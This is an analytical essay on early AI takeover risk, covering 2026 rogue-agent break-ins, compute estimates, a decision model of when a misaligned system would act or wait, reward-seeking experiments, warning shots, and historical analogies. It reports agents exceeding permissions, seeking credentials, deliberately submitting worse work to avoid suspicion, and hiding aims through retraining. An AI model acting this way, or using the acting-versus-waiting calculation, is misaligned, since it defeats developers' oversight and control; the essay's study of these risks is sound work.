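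The assessment is reassuring about what would happen once a company started investigating, but a company needs a reason to investigate. In the July incident a few months later, people at OpenAI stopped the agents quickly once an alert had given them that reason. The incident was a weak test of whether agents could resist a shutdown, because these agents were trying to do well in an evaluation and had little reason to care what happened afterwards.

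METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". Its conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and the companies have since built more capable ones.

### How people read the summer's incidents

People drew very different conclusions from the break-ins by models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cotra judged the OpenAI case to be more than halfway to takeover because it went so far beyond earlier cheating, which typically involved one agent altering a test or finding the answers. In July more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden foothold in the company, which is where Cotra's takeover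 scenario begins.

Critics put more weight on what people had done. Veiga reported that some observers pointed to guardrails that people had disabled in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a contractor called Irregular had wrongly allowed Meta's model to reach the internet, and Anthropic blamed the same error for its three cases. Meta's model was told to hack a fictitious company and broke into a real one whose website used the same name. This is good evidence that the test was badly run, but it does little to show that the model had aims of its own.

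Hugging Face may also have been an unusually exposed target. Simon Willison (2026) relayed Martin Alderson's observation that its business is to run other people's untrusted models and code. This gives an attacker more openings than most companies do, however much Hugging Face spends on security. Even OpenAI limited its warning to agents "without proper safeguards", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

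Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person, which makes for good headlines but hides the important issues. Moody still finds parts of the incidents worrying. The objection is fair for headlines about machines rebelling, but it doesn't apply to METR's use of the term, which depends on whether people knew about and allowed a deployment, not on what the software wanted.

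Cotra's estimate is mostly about what the agents tried to do, while the critics mostly focus on what the agents could reach. The agents in the OpenAI case took permissions that nobody had meant to give them, and gained some computing power as a result. They gained no lasting income, machinery, legal authority or human helpers. Measured by what they could reach, they were well short of halfway, and they soon lost what they had. Cotra would answer that agents don't need to seize the rest if the company keeps supplying it. "More than halfway" is therefore largely a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. The July incident is weak evidence about that, though OpenAI did respond by isolating its test environments more strictly and tightening their internet access.

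### How many chips a million agents need

An AI system needs computer chips to run on, whatever else it controls. If a million agents each produce 50 tokens a second, they produce 50 million tokens a second in total. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, they need 25,000 chips.

Measured figures are now better than that. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* gives results from a standard industry test using DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025. In the fast version, which requires about 67 tokens a second for each user, a rack of 72 GB300 chips produced 260,098 tokens a second, or about 3,600 per chip. A preview of NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, produced 652,750, or about 9,100 per chip. In a slower version, each user gets 12.5 tokens a second, which is still somewhat faster than the rate of about eight that Epoch AI used for human thinking.

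| Chip | Tokens a second for each agent | Tokens a second from each chip | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 50 | 2,000 | 25,000 |
| GB300 | 50 | 3,600 | 13,800 |
| Vera Rubin (preview) | 50 | 9,100 | 5,500 |
| GB300 | 12.5 | 7,000 | 1,800 |
| Vera Rubin (preview) | 12.5 | 16,300 | 770 |

Running a million agents at 50 tokens a second would take about 190 racks of GB300s, or fewer than 80 racks of the newer system. At a little above human speed, they could run on 11 racks of the newer system.

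These figures make it look easier to run many copies than it would be with a larger model, because DeepSeek-R1 is small by current standards. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the outside guess of 800 billion for Mythos is right, and the chips slowed down in proportion to that number, running a million copies at 50 tokens a second each would take about 300,000 GB300s.

Running agents faster also takes more hardware. A chip produces the most when it serves many users at once, which slows its output to each of them. *InferenceX Articles* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes one set-up in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A million agents would need about 4,200 chips at the lower speed and 1.3 million at the higher one, or about 300 times as many chips for ten times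 the speed. Agents also process far more text than chatbots do. The median input in SemiAnalysis's test of coding agents is 140,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 or fewer in its older tests. Chips can reuse most of the work of processing that input from one step to the next, but they have to store the results.

NVIDIA advertises a cost of 12.3 cents per million tokens on GB300 systems. At that price, an agent producing 50 tokens a second would cost about 53 cents a day, and the blogging agent's $200 a week would cover more than 50 such agents. A customer renting the chips would pay more, and a leading model could easily cost 20 times as much, but the price of running one agent is clearly not much of an obstacle. Running a million agents would cost over half a million dollars a day even at NVIDIA's figure, and would require rooms full of equipment that its owners could turn off.

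### Who would keep the machines running

If everyone stopped work, a data centre would probably lose power long before its chips wore out. Even if the power stayed on, half the chips would be gone in under seven years if 10% failed each year. Replacing them would take mines, refineries and some of the most complicated factories in the world.

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. This depends on deployment as well as ability, because a system that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did the work and no robots were there to replace them. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a middle estimate of fifty years.

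Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, in which case better AI would improve robots that factories are already making. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. If Lee is right, hardware could still limit what robots can do even if AI became brilliant.

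Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because automating it is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. Training AI on the work would take years of cooperation from the workers and their employers, so AI would get this knowledge largely with their permission.

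Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000 people, and getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%. Lee expects the last of this work to be especially hard to automate because it is so spread out. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there breaks, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable.

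This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that an early AI system could do without people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could control them. The workers who keep a data centre's power on also keep it on for hospitals and their own homes, so a general strike would hurt them immediately. They would also need to know that something was wrong, and enough of them would have to stop work at the same time. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Lee can imagine AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them, but hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

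Nobody could secretly coerce 30 million people into helping an AI take control. But Cotra argues that once a few thousand would be enough, a small group of frightened or willing helpers could determine whether the takeover succeeds.

### What would show the gap closing

Stix and colleagues use "state of vulnerability" to mean a world in which AI systems have, or could get on their own, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction might be enough to trigger it, so in their view solving alignment would not completely remove the danger.

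Inside the companies, the clearest signs would be agents working for days instead of hours without human direction, and human experts reviewing a shrinking share of the changes to how new models learn. METR's assessment also gives a baseline. If METR repeated it and found that agents could keep a rogue deployment running despite a determined effort to shut it down, the most reassuring part of its original conclusion would no longer hold.

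The growth of payment tools would matter more if banks and power companies let agents use them without approval. An agent that covered its own computing costs for several months, with no sponsor making up its losses, would show that cancelling an account is no longer enough to stop an agent. A law allowing AI systems to hold property in their own name would show the same, although its passage would at least be public.

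For physical work, Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that produces and powers AI chips and count the people it can't operate without. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. If factories instead keep buying specialised machines that do 99% of a job and hiring people for the rest, Lee would take that as a sign that AI will continue to need people.

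All of these measure how much access AI has gained. It would be just as useful to know how much of that access people could still take back. A bank or government department could find out by switching off its agents for a week each year and recording what stopped working. If the list grew every year, the managers would be losing the ability to withdraw access, even if no agent had ever done anything wrong.

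## Whether an early system would act or wait

An AI system with enough ability and access to attempt a takeover might still never try. It might have no use for control, or judge that it would probably lose.

### What power-seeking requires

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true before an AI system sought power over people. The system would have to make plans, act on them, and keep to them long enough to finish. Seeking power would have to be among the plans it considered. It would also need a goal for the world with a long enough time frame for power to help. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power but wouldn't have time to steal any. Finally, seeking power would have to be the best choice overall, given the system's other goals and options.

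Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and aims, and that companies are working toward the rest because an agent that runs a business needs them. Of these conditions, long-term aims are the least certain. Many useful tasks are short, and developers have no strong commercial reason to build a system whose aims extend indefinitely into the future. But customers want help with growing a company over five years or investing for retirement. Training could also produce longer-term aims than anyone intended, for example if a model trained to be harmless tried to prevent harm centuries from now.

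To show how much the last condition involves, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Nearly anyone could use $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live in hiding, she might go to prison, and she may like her job. The common argument that power would help an AI with almost any goal is like pointing out that the employee could use the money, without considering her reasons not to steal it.

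If a superintelligence could win easily in many different ways, this argument would be nearly enough. The system would have little risk of failing, and it could choose a method that avoided anything it was reluctant to do. An early system would have fewer methods and a much greater risk of failure. Most obviously, it would lack a good opportunity, and it might also lack long-term aims.

### The choice between acting and waiting

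Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on a weak system being able to wait. But developers keep training their models, which could change a model's aims, and soon replace them with new ones. Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and moved on to Opus 5 later that year. A system with aims of its own might be retrained or replaced before it was strong enough to take control.

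Suppose success is worth 1 to the system, and failure or replacement is worth 0. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability *p₁*, so acting is worth *p₁*. If it waits, it has probability *s* of surviving with the same aims and, if it does, probability *p₂* of succeeding, so waiting is worth *s* × *p₂*. Let *p₁* be 0.05 and *p₂* be 0.6.

The system's third option is to give up on control and keep cooperating. This is the best choice when its value, *c*, is greater than both *p₁* and *s* × *p₂*.

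| Chance of lasting (*s*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Cooperation is best if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.083 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Waiting is better for the system than acting now if it has more than about an 8% chance of lasting. If it is unlikely to last, seeking control is worth little whether it acts now or waits, so cooperation needs to offer only a little to be the best option.

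How much an AI system would gain by cooperating with people depends on its aims. A system that aims to do its assigned work well would get nearly everything it wants by cooperating, while one with an aim people would never allow would get almost nothing, although it could disclose that aim and bargain for part of it.

Developers could lower *s* by retraining and replacing models more often. In this example, people would then see more attempts to take control but fewer successes. A system with a 50% chance of lasting would wait, and would have a 30% chance of eventually taking control. A system with a 5% chance of lasting would act at once, and would have only a 5% chance of succeeding.

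A system could also reconsider every month. If its chance of success doubled every six months, that chance would grow by about 12% a month, and waiting another month would be worthwhile as long as the risk of being replaced in that month was below about 11%. The chance can't keep doubling once it is near 100%, so even a very patient system would eventually have little to gain by waiting.

### Why a real system might choose differently

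The case for acting early depends heavily on treating replacement as no better than failure. A system might not mind replacement much if its successor had similar aims. With *s* at 0.05, waiting becomes the better choice if replacement is worth just over 2% of the value of success. This assumes that a failed attempt is still worth nothing. That is plausible, because people who had caught one system would try hard to make sure the next one was different.

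Retraining might also leave a system's aims unchanged. If a system already did whatever training rewarded, training would put no particular pressure on its aims to change or to stay the same, so they might still drift. A capable system might learn to protect its aims by influencing its own training. If that turned out to be easier than taking control, the first system able to take control could protect its aims that way and wait.

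An early system may not weigh acting against waiting. Existing models are very good at some things and bad at others, and an early system might likewise attack on impulse or wait when it had no good reason to. Any system with even a 5% chance of taking control would presumably have to be very good at planning, but it could plan a break-in well and still misjudge whether a retrained version of itself would pursue the same aims. Developers give models plenty of practice at hacking in tests, but probably very little at this kind of judgment.

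### Evidence about motives

The calculation matters only if AI systems have aims that people would want to stop them from pursuing. Some evidence about this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a "grader", usually an automated program, scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

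Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

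| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

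A model that pursues a high score for its own sake isn't obviously a danger to human control, because it can get the score by cooperating and may have no reason to plan beyond the end of the task. A very capable one, though, might try to take over the scoring. A model could also pursue high scores to avoid retraining until it had more influence, which would make it the patient system in the calculation. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both kinds of model, so their test shows that training can make a model prioritize the grader over its developers, but doesn't show whether the model would eventually try to take control.

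Real incidents provide better evidence of how models behave outside staged scenarios. Anthropic found four incidents, one more than it first disclosed, in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It studied the models' reasoning and reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

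In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It needed the number to register an email address, and the address to upload malicious software. So it sought resources as a means to an end, as the common argument about power predicts, but its goal was to complete a security exercise, and each incident lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic made it clearer in reruns that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

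Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but the search would probably have missed a model that made long-term plans without going online. Another limitation is that Anthropic was investigating its own products, though it has signed an agreement for METR to conduct an independent investigation.

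In its assessment from early 2026, METR likewise knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to seize control. Companies report alignment test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

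The simplest explanation for all this is that the models of 2026 have the goal of finishing their tasks or getting high scores, and have no long-term aims that would make control useful. But a model with a well-hidden long-term aim would leave much the same record, so the evidence is a better guide to what these models usually do than to whether a rare exception exists.

### Whether flawed systems would fail first

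If many AI systems wanted control, the worst planners among them might give people a warning by acting too early. Suppose each system needs ten years to prepare but has to estimate this for itself, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate acts first, so the more systems there are, the earlier and less prepared the first attempt will tend to be.

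| Systems making independent estimates | Average time of the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years |
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

With 1,000 systems, the first attempt would come more than six years too soon and would probably fail. People would then know the danger was real, and could tighten security or stop building such systems. Other systems, expecting a crackdown, might reveal themselves too rather than keep waiting.

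However, the argument works only if the estimates are independent. A million copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so they might count as only one system in the table. A handful of companies build the leading models, often with similar methods, which suggests the first few rows are more realistic than the last. The argument also requires that many systems want control. If only one in a thousand did, there might be no incompetent system to get caught and alert people to a competent one.

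People may also fail to notice a warning. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Franzen describes a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used library of software packages, in May. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. Most people heard about the RubyGems incident only after the attack on Hugging Face became public, two months after the incident happened. An early attempt might also be so clumsy that people would stop worrying.

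Competent systems could also learn from the failures. Later models train on text that includes news reports and investigations of earlier incidents, so they may learn how earlier models were caught. Some models already take detection into account. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

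Even if no model tried to learn from past failures, developers could accidentally teach models to hide their aims. Suppose 10 of 100 models have dangerous aims, and a test exposes 8 of the 10. If the developer discards those 8, 2 of the remaining 92 are dangerous, or about 2%. If the developer instead retrains the 8 until they pass, and half of them learn to hide their aims rather than give them up, 6 of the 100 are dangerous. Retraining still reduces the danger, but much less than discarding does, and the test can't find any of the 6. A warning shot is therefore most useful if developers are willing to abandon a model that fails, which is the most expensive response.

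### How people responded in autumn 2026

The July incident was a mild test of the warning-shot argument, because the agents were not trying to take control of people. People might respond more strongly to an attempted takeover.

Calls to slow down came quickly, many from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and made the same promise. At the end of the month, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the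 U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Cotra wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. There is no clear sign that progress as a whole has slowed. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this finding mostly covers the months before Amodei's call, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the call. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were still rising fast in public models and becoming harder to measure.

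The promise of access has had more visible results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Three weeks later, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also said that the public version of the risk report understated how much AI development was accelerating.

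Outsiders had therefore found something important that the public would not otherwise have known. Anthropic could still redact confidential evidence, but it could not stop METR from disclosing that it had done so.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase, so the company may still grant that access.

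Anthropic has also tested whether its newer models would repeat the behaviour behind its own incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain some of the improvement, but it still finds the newer models' behaviour concerning. These models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real internet.

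## How past technologies and conquerors gained power

People stopped the AI incidents of 2026 before any system gained lasting control, so those incidents can't show how a small early advantage becomes permanent, or why it usually doesn't. For evidence on that, those who expect AI to spread slowly often cite electricity, and some who fear an early takeover cite the Spanish conquests. Neither example involves a machine with its own plans, so their value as evidence depends largely on which parts of the history would apply to one.

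### Electric power in factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by pointing out that electricity had also done little at first. According to an article at History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Electricity's share of the power used in American factories passed half only around 1919, nearly four decades after those first stations, and reached almost 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

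A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and built strong walls to hold up the shafts. When they first bought electric motors, many kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn the shaft for a group of machines. The big gains came later, when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in a light, single-storey building, and change one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

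Factory owners waited because it made little financial sense to replace usable buildings. Cheap power from central stations also arrived late, partly because utilities could build large regional networks only after they had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to reorganise the work.

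For about three decades, the output American manufacturing got from the same labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, or at most about 35% in total. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, or over 60% in total.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI fits the early decades of factory electrification well. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves their jobs unchanged is much like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft. Their account fits the 1920s less well, because productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries at about the same time. Decades of slow change did not mean that later change would be slow too, and anyone who had judged electricity by its effects in 1910 would have badly underestimated it.

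### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Slow adoption was not limited to electricity. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The study covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries.

Adoption dates are hard to observe, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from how fast use was growing. In their model, use climbs steeply just after a country adopts a technology and then levels off, so a country where use is still climbing steeply must have adopted the technology recently. An American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788, and Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the same paper, dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

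The method often fails. For 394 of the 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology's invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs and another 51 whose estimates were too imprecise. The remaining estimates vary widely. In the draft, the average lag is 47 years and the median is 35, because a few very slow cases raise the average.

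Newer technologies have spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner. At that rate, a technology invented 35 years after one with a 15-year lag would have no lag. Comin and Hobijn say the trend can't go on forever, but it had already lasted about 200 years.

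In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries had caught up with one another three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

Software should spread faster still. A copy costs almost nothing and runs on computers and phones that people already own, the supplier can update every copy overnight, and companies don't have to rebuild their premises to use it. AI may also help with the reorganisation that held electricity back, since a model can rewrite a company's procedures. But the chips and power stations that AI depends on still take years to build.

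An adoption lag shows when a technology arrived, but not how much people depend on it. *How do new technologies diffuse* finds that even after adopting technologies, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones. The average country's lag is also a poor guide to an early takeover, because lags vary widely and a system that gained control would probably start where people had built it. By these estimates, the United States adopted steamships 146 years before Nigeria.

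### The Post Office's Horizon software

A technology can spread quickly when one organisation orders everyone to use it. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL, in branches across the country. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to use it. Faults in Horizon could show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible for them.

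Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions. Other subpostmasters used their savings to repay money they had never taken, and some lost their homes. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

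People believed the Post Office's Horizon software for reasons that had little to do with how good it was. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have provided it. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. It also denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could.

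Horizon also worked well enough for most people. If there were about 14,000 branches, 900 convictions over 16 years come to about one branch in 250 each year. Almost everyone else saw a reliable system and assumed the accused were thieves. An AI system that made a million decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy could still treat 1,000 people unjustly each day, and each of them might find it just as hard to be believed.

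*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had been far from reliable. That judgment came two decades after Horizon was installed, even though the victims had lawyers, journalists and members of Parliament on their side. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

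The Horizon case is good evidence that a system can have power over people long before it is smarter than they are. Horizon was worse at bookkeeping than many of the people who went to prison because of it. But it had no aims, so it gained nothing for itself and its faults served no purpose. Managers decided to trust it, prosecutors brought the charges, and any of them could have stopped. An AI system with an aim could make mistakes that all helped it, for example by casting suspicion on whoever was most likely to switch it off. The slow correction in the Horizon case suggests that people might take a long time to notice such a pattern.

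### Two computer worms

An institution gave Horizon its authority, but a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, can spread without anyone's permission. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that was apparently meant to spread quietly. Because of a design mistake, it repeatedly infected the same machines until many were too slow to use.

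The usual estimate is that the Morris worm reached about 6,000 computers. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later said that this number came from guesses that there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected 10% of them. A US government report estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. Researchers at several universities analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within a couple of days.

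Morris's worm reached a large part of the internet within hours and did real damage, but it gave nobody any power. Morris had no more control over the infected machines than their owners did. When a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, the clogged network delayed the message until it was of little use.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much closer to what people now fear from AI. It turned Windows computers into a botnet that could take instructions from its makers. Estimates of its peak size vary, but many are around 10 million computers. It spread to hospitals and armed forces, and the French navy reportedly had to ground some fighter planes because crews couldn't download their flight plans.

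Microsoft had issued a security fix about a month before the Conficker worm appeared, but millions of machines still didn't have it. Slow adoption helped the attacker in this case because the fix was itself a technology that people had to adopt, whereas slow adoption is usually a reason to expect AI to gain power slowly.

Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a group to fight Conficker. They tried to cut the infected machines off from the worm's makers, who responded by releasing new versions. The makers briefly used the botnet in 2009 to send spam and sell fake security software, but the attack on the internet that many people feared never came. In a 2011 review, the group said its main success was keeping the makers from controlling the botnet, and its main failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Hundreds of thousands of machines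 were still infected years later.

Conficker therefore supports part of Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet. It shows that malicious software can stay on a huge number of machines for years because many owners never notice it or never bother to remove it. But to use those machines, Conficker's makers also needed a way to send them orders, which defenders could attack.

A swarm of AI agents that directed hijacked devices from a data centre would probably have the same weakness. But the agents might need only hours to produce each new version, while Conficker's makers took weeks. Defenders with similar agents could speed up too, but they would still depend on owners to install the fixes.

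### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small group with a modest lead can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. He is not a historian, and he invited corrections to the blog post.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and lost much of his army when the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, rose against him. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge army of local allies and took the city. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic, and also captured the emperor. After 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean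 for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks technology partly explains the conquests, but that the invaders' lead was not overwhelming. Spanish soldiers in armour could still die, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests the invaders succeeded because they were also skilled in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise, and the people they met often misjudged them.

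If so, an AI system might need only to be somewhat better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and military software, and might not need astonishing new weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end its advisers are the real rulers, because they can use the people who obey them against the people who don't. The conquistadors fought one another throughout their conquests, so AI systems might not have to be united either.

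### What historians reply

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) instead attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among the native peoples, and steel swords, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Guns were few, slow and useless when the powder got damp. Swords let the Spaniards survive long enough for their allies to rescue them, while epidemics broke up the defence. Restall thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these three factors had been missing.

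Native allies did most of the fighting in Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* gives him about 1,000 Spanish and 75,000 native warriors for the final assault, so roughly one soldier in 76 was Spanish. Kokotajlo's figure of up to 200,000 allies would make it about one in 200. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives".

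Restall has since decided that even the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too much credit, because local leaders often started the alliances. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews several recent histories that take the same approach. In one, Stefan Rinke describes the Tlaxcalans and others joining the small Spanish force because this helped them bring down their own enemies.

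The conquests were also less complete than they sound. Inca resistance lasted until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Afonso planned to control the ports so thoroughly that Portugal could shut everyone else out of the trade. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and rival merchants kept using the Red Sea route, though Kokotajlo describes the plan as complete by that year.

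In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. Disease helped them in the Americas. In Asia and Africa they mostly deferred to strong rulers, and they dominated the sea largely because those rulers cared more about land. In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, Sharman adds that, unlike the Europeans, other states with equivalent technology almost never used naval force to win trade. His earlier article *Myths of military revolution* also stresses the Europeans' ability to find local support.

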